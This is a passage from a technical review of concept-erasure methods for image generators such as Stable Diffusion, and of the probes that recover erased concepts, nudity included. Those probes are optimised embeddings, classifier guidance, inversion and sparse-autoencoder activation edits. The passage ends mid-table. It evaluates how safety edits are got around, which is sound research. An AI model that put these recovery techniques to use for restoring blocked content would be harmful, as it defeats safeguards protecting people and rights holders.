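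In the inpainting probe, the test with partial pictures mentioned earlier, the model fills in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the target. The classifier found the target in 77.7% of the unedited model's pictures, 69.1% of those from UCE and ESD-x, and 61.7% of those from gradient ascent, the lowest of the seven.

The square is 225 pixels wide in a picture of 512 by 512, so the researchers supplied 81% of the picture given to the classifier. A church with its roof and tower in view is still recognisable if the model paints a bush over the door. To interpret the scores, we would need the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures with the square left grey. If that were 60%, gradient ascent's 61.7% would mean the model had contributed almost nothing. Without that baseline, the scores only show that the edits lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

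The CLIP scores are more useful, because Lu and colleagues computed them on the filled-in square alone. The unedited model scored about 30, UCE 26.9 and ESD-x 26.8. When UCE and ESD-x drew whole pictures from the target's name, they scored only 22.4 and 21.1, so the surroundings restored much of the likeness. The surroundings hardly changed the score for gradient ascent, which was 24.3 with the name and 23.9 or 24.8 in the square, depending on the version of the study. The two versions assign the same three scores (23.9, 24.8 and 25.9) differently to gradient ascent, ESD-u and the task vector, so the order of these three methods is unreliable, but all three score below UCE and ESD-x in both versions.

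Even a good likeness in the square is weak evidence that the concept survives. A model can continue a golf ball's dimples across a gap mostly by copying texture from the edges, and it might be able to do that for an object it had never seen.

### What appears in its place

Lu and colleagues also tracked how the replacements changed as the erasure progressed. At each stage, they generated 25 images from the target's name, converted them to CLIP embeddings, and measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original model's images and how widely the embeddings were spread.

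With gradient ascent, the average moved away steadily and the spread stayed narrow. For example, after the erasure of "English springer spaniel", the model kept drawing one other kind of dog, even when the researchers used the probes. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the average moved quickly at first and then levelled off, and the images became more varied. Both patterns are what would be expected from the two mechanisms. Of the seven methods, gradient ascent also produced the images with the highest CLIP similarity to the target when given the target's name, although the classifier almost never recognised the target in them, a combination that images of the wrong breed of dog would produce.

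The fit is weaker than it first appears. The shape of the curves may come from the training objectives. ESD trains towards a fixed prediction, so its images stop changing once it reaches that prediction, whereas gradient ascent has no end point and keeps changing them. Consistent replacements don't prove destruction either, because a UCE edit with "dog" as the neutral word would produce dogs every time by avoidance alone. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can have consistent results. A narrow spread might even indicate damage. Miao and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often produce visibly abnormal images for the erased concept, and CLIP may place images that are broken in the same way close together.

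In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues also tested whether the replacement existed before the erasure. For four concepts, they searched for an embedding that produced the replacement, once in the original model and once in the edited one, and generated 100 images from each. The original model was more consistent in three of the four cases. For the spaniel, its images were an average distance of 2.58 from the replacement, compared with 6.81 for the edited model. They conclude that the replacement was probably a highly likely image even before the erasure. But the original model can draw many things given the right embedding, so the experiment shows only that it could draw this dog, not that the dog was especially likely.

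### Methods that fit neither category

The task vector method appears to destroy the concept when it is tested with text probes. Neither an optimised embedding nor optimised wording makes the model draw the target in much more than 10% of images. With classifier guidance, however, the model draws the target in 30.2% of images, almost as many as with RECE. In the workshop paper, the images it produced in place of the target became more varied as erasure progressed, though less so than ESD's.

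STEREO is more robust. The rate is 1.1% with extra noise and 5.8% with guidance, but 20.3% with both, about the same as when the original model runs the first ten steps. Its replacements also don't fit the prediction for destruction. Their CLIP similarity to the target's name was the lowest of the seven methods, while gradient ascent's was the highest.

RECE resists optimised wording much better than optimised embeddings. The target appears in only 7.2% of images with optimised wording, a lower rate than with the task vector, but in 58.2% with an optimised embedding. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues count as avoidance, produces the target from an optimised embedding less than half as often as ESD-x does.

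There is little reason to expect methods to fall into two separate groups, because the U-Net uses the same weights for its predictions with and without a prompt, so almost any edit will change both $p(x)$ and $p(c\mid x)$ to some extent. A task vector could well make the target a hundred times less likely but not a hundred thousand times, and a strong enough input would then still bring it back. On this view, methods differ in how far they lower each factor, and "avoidance" and "destruction" describe the two extremes.

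Lu and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the differences in resistance. Gradient ascent and task vectors learn from example images of the target, while UCE and ESD work from its name, and an edit tied to a name may be easier to get around with other inputs. They acknowledge that this overlaps with the earlier explanation, because an edit that depends on the name will tend to change the guidance. The name-based explanation also doesn't fit their set-up perfectly, since they trained gradient ascent on images with matching prompts. They leave open whether a method that relies on prompts can achieve destruction. STEREO, which they added in the later study, suggests that such a method can at least come close. It searches for prompts and erases against them, and it resists an optimised embedding as well as the task vector does.

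### The price of resistance

The most resistant methods also do the most general damage, as the last column of the table shows. Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for robustness, which is also the starting point for *CGCE*, a method discussed below. As in the handover experiment, the damage alone is too small to explain gradient ascent's resistance.

However, the trade-off varies a lot between methods. Compared with UCE, ESD-u loses less than 5 points of accuracy on unrelated concepts and lowers the success rate of an optimised embedding by 39 points. The task vector loses another 10 points of accuracy and lowers that success rate by a further 26. STEREO loses nearly 8 more points of accuracy with no gain on that probe, though it does much better under classifier guidance.

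Each method also appears at only one setting. The researchers trained gradient ascent for 60 updates on most concepts and for 10 on spaniels and garbage trucks, because longer training can easily break the model. A different number of updates would have put it elsewhere on the scale. Results from seven methods at one setting each can show that existing tools involve a trade-off, but not that every possible tool does.

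Some of the "unrelated" concepts in this test are related to the erased one. The test uses ten images for each of the other twelve concepts, so a model with Van Gogh erased is tested on Picasso and Warhol as well as on parachutes. Some of the measured harm may therefore be to related concepts, and Lu and colleagues find that destruction affects these more than avoidance does.

### From resistance to removal

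A model may still contain the target even if none of the probes tried can recover it. If the researchers had stopped after the two text searches, the task vector's highest rate would have been 10.3%, and it would have looked much like gradient ascent, but classifier guidance tripled that rate.

*CGCE* (2025) is a clearer counterexample because it reports robust erasure without changing the generator's weights. A lightweight classifier detects unwanted concepts in the text embedding and alters the embedding before it reaches the generator. However well this resists hostile prompts, the generator retains everything it learned, and users can switch the classifier off like any other add-on.

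A test that bypasses the text, such as inpainting, might expose this arrangement. But a defence can also monitor the latent. *M-ErasureBench* describes an add-on called IRECE that, at a chosen denoising step, uses cross-attention maps for the target's name to locate where the target is forming. In one version, the maps come from the erased model itself, which can only work if that model still connects the name with the right part of the latent. Such a defence is harder to bypass because part of the system can still detect the target.

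Failed probes are evidence that a concept is gone only to the extent that they would have succeeded if it were still there. The results for plain avoidance are encouraging. A UCE edit leaves every layer outside cross-attention unchanged, and the strongest combination of probes recovered the target in three quarters of the images. The same probes fail against gradient ascent, which is good evidence that gradient ascent does something different from UCE, but much weaker evidence that it removes the concept. All these probes use only finished images, so a model that still represents a parachute but draws it badly would appear to have lost the concept. Tests on activations could detect the remaining representation.

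### Is an unlikely concept absent?

Destruction, as defined, lowers the probability of generating the concept. That probability can't reach zero in a sampler that adds fresh Gaussian noise at the end, because such noise can in principle produce any latent. Lu and his co-workers sketch a proof that adding noise gives an erased concept a positive probability of returning, assuming the model still contains weak traces of it. The conclusion is true, but it would also be true of an untrained network, so we can't infer from it whether traces remain.

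The likelihood below which a concept counts as forgotten therefore has to be above zero. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) count a concept as forgotten when the model no longer generates it with a reasonable likelihood. This criterion works for prompts that ask for the concept but not for unconditional likelihood, because almost everything a model can draw is unlikely when the prompt is empty. For example, the unedited Stable Diffusion readily draws a tench, a freshwater fish and one of the study's ten objects, on request, but presumably does so extremely rarely without being prompted. The relevant measure is how far the edit lowered the likelihood, but measuring this for a tench by direct counting would require a huge number of images.

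Even an enormous drop can leave most of the concept in place. Take the two-cluster example from the last section, with cats at +10 and everything else at −10, and let $\pi$ be the share of cats. For a latent $x$ with signal share $a$, the best guess at the finished picture is

$$10\,\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{10\sqrt a\,x}{1-a}\right)$$

Tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the guess is close to a cat if the sum in the brackets is well above zero and close to something else if it is well below. The first term, which reflects how common cats are, is 0 when half of all pictures show cats and −6.9 when one in a million does. The second term reflects what the latent already shows, and equals $100a/(1-a)$ for a typical latent on the way to a cat, where $x=10\sqrt a$.

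The second term exceeds 6.9 once the signal share passes about 6.5%, which Stable Diffusion reaches after about 13 of 50 steps. Before that point, the model with one cat in a million turns a forming cat into something else, but soon afterward it finishes the cat almost exactly as the original would. At a signal share of 10%, its guess is 9.996 and the original's is 10.000 to three decimals. This model would pass any test that started from noise and used moderately strong inputs. But in about three quarters of the denoising steps, it would still predict the noise for cats almost correctly, which it could hardly do without representing cats.

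Gradient ascent's low scores in the handover experiment don't rule out a model of this kind, because the handovers came at signal shares of about 2% and 4%, too early for the second term to dominate. Other evidence suggests that gradient ascent does more than make the target rare. Its training objective worsens the noise predictions for pictures of the target at every step. In the inpainting probe, the surroundings give the model very strong evidence of what belongs in the hole, yet the filled-in square looked no more like the target than the pictures the model drew from the name alone. This result is consistent with a real loss of the concept, but a model that fills in every kind of picture badly would produce it too.

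## Whether a recovered image shows that the concept survived

Inversion starts from a complete picture of the target, such as a church, whereas the researchers supplied only most of the picture in the inpainting probe. Inversion then searches for a starting noise from which the erased model reproduces that picture. If the model can still produce the church, it seems to still represent churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues first made this argument in December 2024.

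### Starting noises for erased pictures

They tested nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, though not every method on every target. The six targets were churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench, Van Gogh's style and explicit content. They hypothesized that a properly erased model should have no likely starting noise that leads to a good picture of the target.

The erased models reproduced the pictures well. After ESD erased churches, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely a copy matches the original, was 28.8 decibels for church pictures, compared with 28.7 for the unedited model. A PSNR of 28.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

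To judge whether the noises were likely, Rusanovsky and colleagues computed the negative log-likelihood of each one (a number that rises as a noise becomes less probable) and compared the results for two sets of pictures:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{noises for target pictures},\ \text{random noises})}{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{noises for other pictures},\ \text{random noises})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one histogram have to move to turn it into another. A relative distance $d$ of 1 means that the target's noises are no more unusual than those for everyday photographs from COCO, and successful erasure should produce a high value. Rusanovsky and colleagues report a maximum of 2.49 on this test, for parachutes after ESD (their detailed results give 2.43). They concluded that the noises for erased and ordinary pictures still overlap considerably.

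For contrast, they drew a hypothetical well-forgotten concept with a relative distance of 43. The averages in their published version show that the EMD works with squared differences. The forgotten concept's noises average 34,400, the ordinary pictures' 24,900 and random noises 23,200. The first two averages exceed the random one by 11,200 and 1,700, and $(11{,}200/1{,}700)^2$ is about 43. A relative distance of 2.49 therefore means the target's noises lie only about 1.6 times as far from random noise as those for other pictures.

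The unedited model's results, which are in the supplement, are the most informative part of the study.

| Target | Recognised after ESD (%) | Recognised, unedited model (%) | Relative distance after ESD | Relative distance, unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96 | 96 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 84 | 82 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 98 | 96 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 78 | 78 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
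| Van Gogh | 88 | 88 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

The relative distance varies much more between targets than between the two models. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a value below 1 indicates that a method cut off the text without making the model forget the concept, but the value for tench is below 1 even in the unerased model. The highest value, for parachutes after ESD, isn't a sign of forgetting either. The parachutes' noises moved closer to random noise after ESD, with the EMD falling from 453,000 to 386,000. The relative distance rose only because the noises for ordinary photographs moved closer by a larger proportion.

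Rusanovsky and colleagues take the similarity between erased and unedited models as evidence that erasure left the concept in place. The similarity could also arise because the measure responds to features such as smooth skies and fine brickwork, and so would give much the same value for any good image generator. To decide between these explanations, we would need to apply the measure to a model that lacks the concept, and the study doesn't include one.

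They also found that many starting noises can produce the same picture. They found 1,000 for one picture of a garbage truck, using a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks, and suggest that full erasure may be intractable. The average cosine distance between these noises was 0.71. Independent random noises of this size almost always have a distance within 0.03 of 1, so the 1,000 noises have a lot in common, presumably because they all encode the same truck.

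### What counts as a likely noise

A starting noise for Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=8{,}192\,\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\|z\|^2\approx 15{,}056+\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

The squares of the numbers average 1, so the second term averages 8,192 and the total about 23,250. Each square has a variance of 2, so half their sum has a variance of 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90. For nearly all random noises, the total is therefore between about 22,980 and 23,520.

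The most likely noise is all zeros and has a value of 15,056. That is 90 standard deviations below the average, so a random draw never comes near it. Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it produces poor pictures. A good starting noise should be typical, with a value near 23,250, rather than as likely as possible.

Inverting one church picture in an erased model gave a noise with a value of 23,050, about 2.2 standard deviations below typical. About one random noise in 70 is at least that low. Shuffling small squares of the same picture before inversion gave a value of 23,890, about 7 standard deviations above typical, which fewer than one random noise in a hundred billion reaches. The formula depends only on the noise's length, $\|z\|$, so this seemingly decisive difference reflects only a difference in length. The church's noise is 1.2% shorter than typical and the shuffled picture's is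 3.8% longer.

By this standard, ordinary photographs don't have likely noises either. In the unedited model used for the church comparison, the EMD between the photographs' noises and random noises is 201,000, and its square root is about 450, or five standard deviations. The noises for churches may be nearly as likely as those for ordinary photographs, but neither set looks like random draws.

The likelihood also ignores how the numbers are arranged. A latent with +1 throughout its left half and −1 throughout its right half has exactly the average value, although it clearly isn't noise. *There and Back Again* (2024) found that standard inversion produces noises in which neighbouring positions are correlated and patterns from the picture are visible. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a more refined inversion method, which may reduce this structure, but their likelihood measure couldn't detect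 any that remained, even the outline of a church.

A typical noise can also lead to a picture that the model almost never draws. Suppose an erased model draws a church only if one particular number of the 16,384 is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. On this measure, the noises that lead to churches then average only about 12 higher than other noises, or an eighth of a standard deviation. The average would rise by a full standard deviation only if churches were rarer than one in $10^{40}$. The measure would therefore not detect even an enormous drop in how often the model draws churches.

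### Why a scrambled picture comes back too

After inverting the shuffled picture of a church, Rusanovsky and colleagues had the erased model regenerate it from the resulting noise, and they then put the squares back in order. The reassembled picture's CLIP score for "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier's confidence that it showed a church had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001. They see this as a worrying sign that models may retain erased concepts.

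A simpler explanation is that the church came from the supplied picture. If no fresh noise is added and the steps are small enough, denoising paths don't cross and can be run backwards. Every latent therefore leads back to exactly one starting noise, whether it shows a church, a scrambled church or a page of handwriting. This is true for any weights, as long as the network's predictions vary smoothly with the latent. In practice the finite steps and the search introduce errors, but the existence of a starting noise is still not evidence of what the model has learned.

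The model does contribute something, since it handles natural pictures better than scrambled ones. It recovered the shuffled picture with a PSNR of only 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact church. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 45 and 12 brightness levels. Rusanovsky and colleagues cite this difference in reply to the objection that inversion is too powerful for the task. But knowledge of walls, skies and straight edges might account for the whole difference, without any knowledge of churches.

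In another test, they generated a picture from a noise about 100 times as long as normal, with a value of about 80 million. Inversion then found a noise with a value of about 24,000 that produced a similar picture, though with a PSNR of only 19.6. The model would never have generated the first picture from random noise, yet the noise found by inversion had what they call a reasonable likelihood.

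Some tests give the model less information about the target. The noise search in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps the ordinary prompt, and it brought concepts back in 70% of cases on average across nine erased models. Even so, Shi, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) that in their own recovery test, a model may be building the target from the information the test supplies.

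### An untrained network that paints Van Gogh

*TINA+* tested this objection. Its inversion uses an empty prompt, so an edit that only blocks the target's name can't interfere. The conference version, from March 2026, had no safeguard against false recoveries. The extended version applied the same inversion to a network with random weights, which contains no information about the target.

*TINA+* reports that a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the untrained network's pictures with standard inversion, and in 60% with the more accurate inversion from the conference version. For generated pictures of a celebrity, the rate rose from 86% to 88%. The more accurate inversion therefore made false recoveries more common, as one would expect if the picture's content comes from the supplied image.

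In the untrained network, the latents on the way back to the starting noise became much weaker than they should be at those steps. *TINA+* adds a penalty against this and a more stable starting point for the search. With both changes, the untrained network's recovery rate fell to 0% for Van Gogh and for the celebrity, but recovery from the erased models continued. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, with the most successful of five text-based searches for comparison.

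| Target | Text search, average of eight methods (%) | Inversion, average of eight methods (%) | Text search, STEREO (%) | Inversion, STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 39.3 | 79.3 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 56.8 | 88.5 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench | 32.3 | 75.0 | 2 | 66 |
| Van Gogh | 46.9 | 66.8 | 0 | 46 |

The result also holds for PixArt, an image generator built on a transformer instead of a U-Net. After the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from it, ordinary prompts never produced one, but inversion recovered 42 of 50.

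This is better evidence than the original study had, because it shows that recovery under the corrected method needs a trained network. It doesn't show that the network must be trained on the target, since one that has learned to generate brick and sky in general might be able to reproduce a church. The correction can't settle this because it checks only the overall strength of each latent. Like the likelihood measure, it ignores how the latent's values are arranged, so a latent could pass the check and still contain the church's outline.

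The classifier may inflate some of the rates as well. *VisualErase* reports that the ImageNet classifier it used for tench often gives that label to fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish. *TINA+* also found that activations in the erased models form separate clusters for four targets, but it ran each target's noises through a different erased model, so differences between the models might explain the clusters.

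### What a valid control has to include

As with activations, the most important comparison is with a model that never learned the target. Let $R$ be the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognises the target after inversion. A rough measure of how much of the concept survived is

$$s=\frac{R_{\text{erased}}-R_{\text{never learned}}}{R_{\text{unedited}}-R_{\text{never learned}}}$$

For Van Gogh, the corrected inversion gives 60% after ESD and 76% for the unedited model. If a model that had never learned his style scored 0%, like the untrained network, $s$ would be 79%. If it scored 55% because it copies brushstrokes as it would any other texture, $s$ would be 24%. The same 60% could therefore mean that most of the concept survived or that little did. If the comparison model scored 55%, STEREO's 46% would make $s$ negative, which would suggest that the edited model steers away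 from a style it could otherwise copy.

All three models need the same pictures, prompts, classifier and inversion settings. Rusanovsky and colleagues report that changing just one setting lowered the PSNR for one church picture from 26.3 to 16.9. The starting noises should also pass a test for patterns as well as one for length.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, but a control on the erased model itself would take less. Researchers could invert pictures of newly designed objects that no model has seen, matched to the target pictures for texture and complexity. If the erased model reproduced these as well as it reproduces churches, its success with churches would be weak evidence that it still represents them. The shuffled church is a crude version of this control, and it is inconclusive because shuffling destroys the ordinary structure of a photograph along with the church.

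### Erasing with pictures as well as words

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, accepts that concepts survive in the way *TINA+* describes and tries to remove them by training on pictures. For Van Gogh, it starts with 100 pictures in his style and makes ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and composition. The erased model should turn a noisy version of the original picture into a realistic one.

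Let $z_{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the painting and $z_{\text{ref}}$ that of its realistic version. *VisualErase* mixes the painting with noise $\varepsilon$ in the usual way to get $z_t$, then calculates which noise prediction would imply the realistic picture:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}})$$

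The second form follows from substituting the mixing formula for $z_t$. The model should predict the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. That multiple is about 0.1 when the signal share is 1%, 1 at 50% and 3 at 90%. Training covers every denoising step, but because the loss is squared, it weights the difference between the pictures about 900 times as heavily at a signal share of 90% as at 1%.

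The model learns this target both with the painting's prompt and with an empty one. A third loss term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's. For styles, training changes all self-attention and cross-attention matrices and takes about 14 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, excluding the time spent preparing the pictures.

After this training, a classifier never recognised Van Gogh's style in the model's images, whether *VisualErase* used ordinary prompts, six text-based searches or the inversion from *TINA+*. For the celebrity, inversion succeeded in 6% of cases, compared with 94% after STEREO. The model's FID on everyday captions was 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0 and better than STEREO's 15.8.

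The ablations show which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Van Gogh recovered by inversion (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the prompt only | 66 | 16.0 |
| Training with the empty prompt only | 2 | 25.3 |
| Both | 0 | 22.0 |
| Both, with the original model's predictions preserved | 0 | 14.7 |
| As above, but changing only cross-attention keys and values | 46 | 21.1 |

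Training on pictures with the prompt still left a recovery rate of 66%, so the pictures alone evidently aren't enough. The empty prompt makes the difference, which fits the earlier distinction between avoidance and destruction. The last row suggests that changing only the keys and values, as UCE does, removes a style poorly even with a much better training objective.

These results also answer part of the objection to inversion. If inversion just copied the supplied picture through any trained network, it should have worked on this model too, since the model still draws ordinary scenes well. The recovery rate therefore depends on something training can change.

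However, *VisualErase* trains the model on almost exactly the situation that *TINA+* tests, a noisy picture of the target with an empty prompt. Five of its six authors also worked on *TINA+*, so an independent test would be valuable. The quantitative results cover one style, one celebrity and explicit content. For tench, the paper shows only examples, because the classifier made mistakes. FID on everyday captions can't show whether the model became worse at imitating Monet or other painters with visible brushwork.

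Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model has lost the concept. *VisualErase* trains the model to turn an almost finished painting into a realistic picture while leaving realistic pictures unchanged. The model therefore has to distinguish the two, like the imagined layer that turned forming cats into dogs.

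## Looking for the concept inside the network

If an edited model still distinguishes Van Gogh's paintings from realistic pictures, its activations must differ between the two, and researchers can look for that difference directly. They can train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the target concept is present, or they can change the activations during generation and check whether the concept comes back. An accurate classifier shows that the activations carry information about the concept, while bringing the concept back shows that the rest of the network can produce it from the changed activations.

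### What a classifier can read

Even if a classifier can read the concept from the activations, the model may not use that information for its output, as Belinkov pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A classifier can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although classifiers could read little of the count there. In the last layer, a classifier could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model that judged factual statements.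 Removing the features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the classifier.

A classifier can even succeed on a model that never learned the concept. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used several unlearning methods to remove one class from image classifiers, then trained a new linear classifier on the last layer's activations. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on the removed class for two standard sets of small photographs, one with ten classes and one with a hundred. Without the new classifier, every model in the table except the originals recognised the removed class at most 0.2% of the time.

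| Model | Ten classes (%) | Hundred classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Random-label | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| SVD | 61.8 | 67.0 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods leave the class in the network's features. This is convincing for Random-label and SalUn in the first column, since both score 15 points above the retrained model. But a linear classifier could still recognise the class most of the time from the retrained model's activations, even though that model had never seen it. With a hundred classes, the classifier did better on the retrained model's activations than on the original model's. Training on other animals and vehicles evidently produces features that also separate a new class. If the retrained model is the reference, all five methods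 pass in the second column, at least for linear classifiers on the last layer.

### Rewriting activations as features

In Stable Diffusion's deepest layers, the activations at one place in the picture are 1,280 numbers, most of which take part in representing many things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites such a vector $h$ as a few active features chosen from a long list:

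$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h-b)+b_e)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b$$

The encoder $W_e$ computes a strength for every feature on the list, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few. The decoder $W_d$ then rebuilds the activations $h$ as $\hat h$, and training makes the two as close as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction in which one feature moves the activations. In the audit described below, the list has four times as many features as $h$ has numbers, and at most 32 are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as horses.

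Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that these features reliably detect and locate objects in a picture but work less well for removing them. Strongly suppressing the "horse" features moved the activations outside their normal range and visibly damaged the picture, while weakly suppressing them left the horse. So they used the features only to find the horse, and overwrote the activations there with activations from other parts of the same picture. A classifier placed just after this step would presumably find little trace of a horse, although the model's weights haven't changed. Failing to detect a concept at one place in the network is therefore poor evidence that it has been removed.

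There are two further reasons for caution about SAEs. The usual scores for how interpretable the features are do not distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), so they need the same untrained-network control as inversion. An SAE can also miss a small concept. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, show that, under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction loss is

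$$L=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s contribution to the activations and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In one language model, the main background directions had about 329 times the energy of the main directions specific to the target. On those figures, capturing another 0.3% of the background lowers the loss about as much as capturing the whole target. An SAE that finds no feature for a small logo may simply have had little reason to learn one.

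### Putting the missing activations back

Shi and colleagues use SAE features to intervene. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as one for a photo of a cat on a busy pavement and one for the same photo with a dog. A case counts only if the original model draws the target for the prompt that names it but not for the other, and the edited model draws it for neither. The researchers train the SAEs only on the original model's activations, then select a few dozen features that respond to the target in the original model and respond much less, or not at all, in the edited one.

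The average responses of these features in the original model define a fixed direction $v$. While the edited model generates new scenes from ordinary prompts, the researchers change its activations from $h$ to $h+\alpha v$, using a strength $\alpha$ chosen on other scenes. As a control, they assign the same values to randomly chosen features. They count the target as recovered if, compared with the random direction, a detector gives the pictures significantly higher scores and the share of pictures in which it finds the target is at least 20 percentage points higher.

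Thirteen concepts and six erasure methods make 78 pairs, of which 67 had enough usable cases. In the other 11, the edited model still drew the target from ordinary prompts too often. The researchers audited each pair twice, once for each of two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. One rule ranks sites by how consistent the original model's response to the target is, and the other by how large that response is relative to the usual activations.

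| Kind of target | Pairs | Recovered, most consistent sites | Recovered, largest-response sites | Recovered by either rule | Mean success, largest-response sites | Random directions, same sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Art styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
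| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The target came back under at least one of the two rules in 26 of 28 pairs for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. The mean success rate was 0.40 with the more successful rule and about 0.22 with the other. The combined count of 40 gives each pair two chances on the same test scenes, so the separate counts for each rule, 22 and 37, are fairer. Shi and colleagues call the whole comparison exploratory, partly because they made some choices after seeing test results.

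The controls show that the direction matters and that recovery depends on supplying roughly what the edit had blocked. At the largest-response sites, a direction taken from a different concept succeeded in 4% of cases. At the most consistent sites, restoring features whose response had weakened after the edit succeeded in 22% of cases, compared with 4% for features whose response had survived.

These features also show how far reading and intervening can come apart. In the original model, they separated prompts with the target from prompts without it with an average score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. In the edited models the score was 0.55. Someone who only read these features would think the concept was almost gone, yet adding the missing values often brought it back. (The low score is partly a result of the selection, which favoured features that had weakened.)

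The effect also depends on when the researchers add the direction. Across 72 audits, the mean success rate was 0.24 when they added it at every denoising step, 0.19 when they added it only in the first half, and 0.09 when they added it only in the second half. For the painter Seurat, the second half usually had the larger effect. In one audit it gave 0.88, compared with 0.06 for the first half. This fits the order in which pictures form, since objects settle early and surface details such as Seurat's small dots of paint come later.

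### Fresh tests and human judgment

Shi and colleagues then fixed every setting in advance and tried new scenes, with cats erased by a UCE edit. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with 0 of 48 for the random direction. This 15-point difference would not have met their own criterion. The same concept and edit had reached 76% in the main comparison. The result fell partly because the new test also kept prompts for which the detector found no cat in the original model's picture. The original model passed in only 21 of the 48 cases, but 7 is still only a third of 21.

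On FLUX, the newer generator, they erased English springer spaniels with the method from *Double Projections*. The detector found the target in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected direction, 8 with a random one and 6 with no intervention. The three-picture difference between the selected and random directions could easily be chance, although the detector's average score rose a little more with the selected direction.

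The human ratings are more encouraging for the method. Three people judged pictures for the UCE edit for cats. They found both a recognisable cat and the scene described in the prompt in 10 of 20 pictures made with the selected direction, 1 of 20 made with a random direction and 16 of 20 from the original model. When the cat reappeared, it was usually in the right scene.

For other targets, pictures could pass the detector without being close to faithful. Bicycles came back in 100% of cases at the largest-response sites, but repeated bicycle frames filled the pictures. The prompts also included a person, and a detector found one in only 1% of these pictures, compared with nearly all of the original model's. In a model edited with ESD-x to remove Seurat's style, the intervention mostly brought back the dots. The classifier labelled 94% of the pictures as Seurat, but when the researchers added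 "a pointillist painting" to its labels, the rate fell to 19%, while the rate for the original model's Seurats fell only from 88% to 75%.

### A class restored after retraining

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on two smaller collections with ten classes each. They applied twelve unlearning methods to make it forget birds in one collection and petrol pumps in the other. They used an SAE to find features specific to the forgotten class. Switching these features off in the original model lowered its accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

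To test an unlearned model, they showed it pictures of the forgotten class and moved those features towards their values in the original model:

$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{unlearned}}+10\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}}-h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

They tried this in three layers, one at a time. For nine of the twelve methods, the table gives accuracy on the forgotten class before the change and the highest accuracy after it.

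| Method | Birds before (%) | Birds after (%) | Petrol pumps before (%) | Petrol pumps after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| RandomLabel | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
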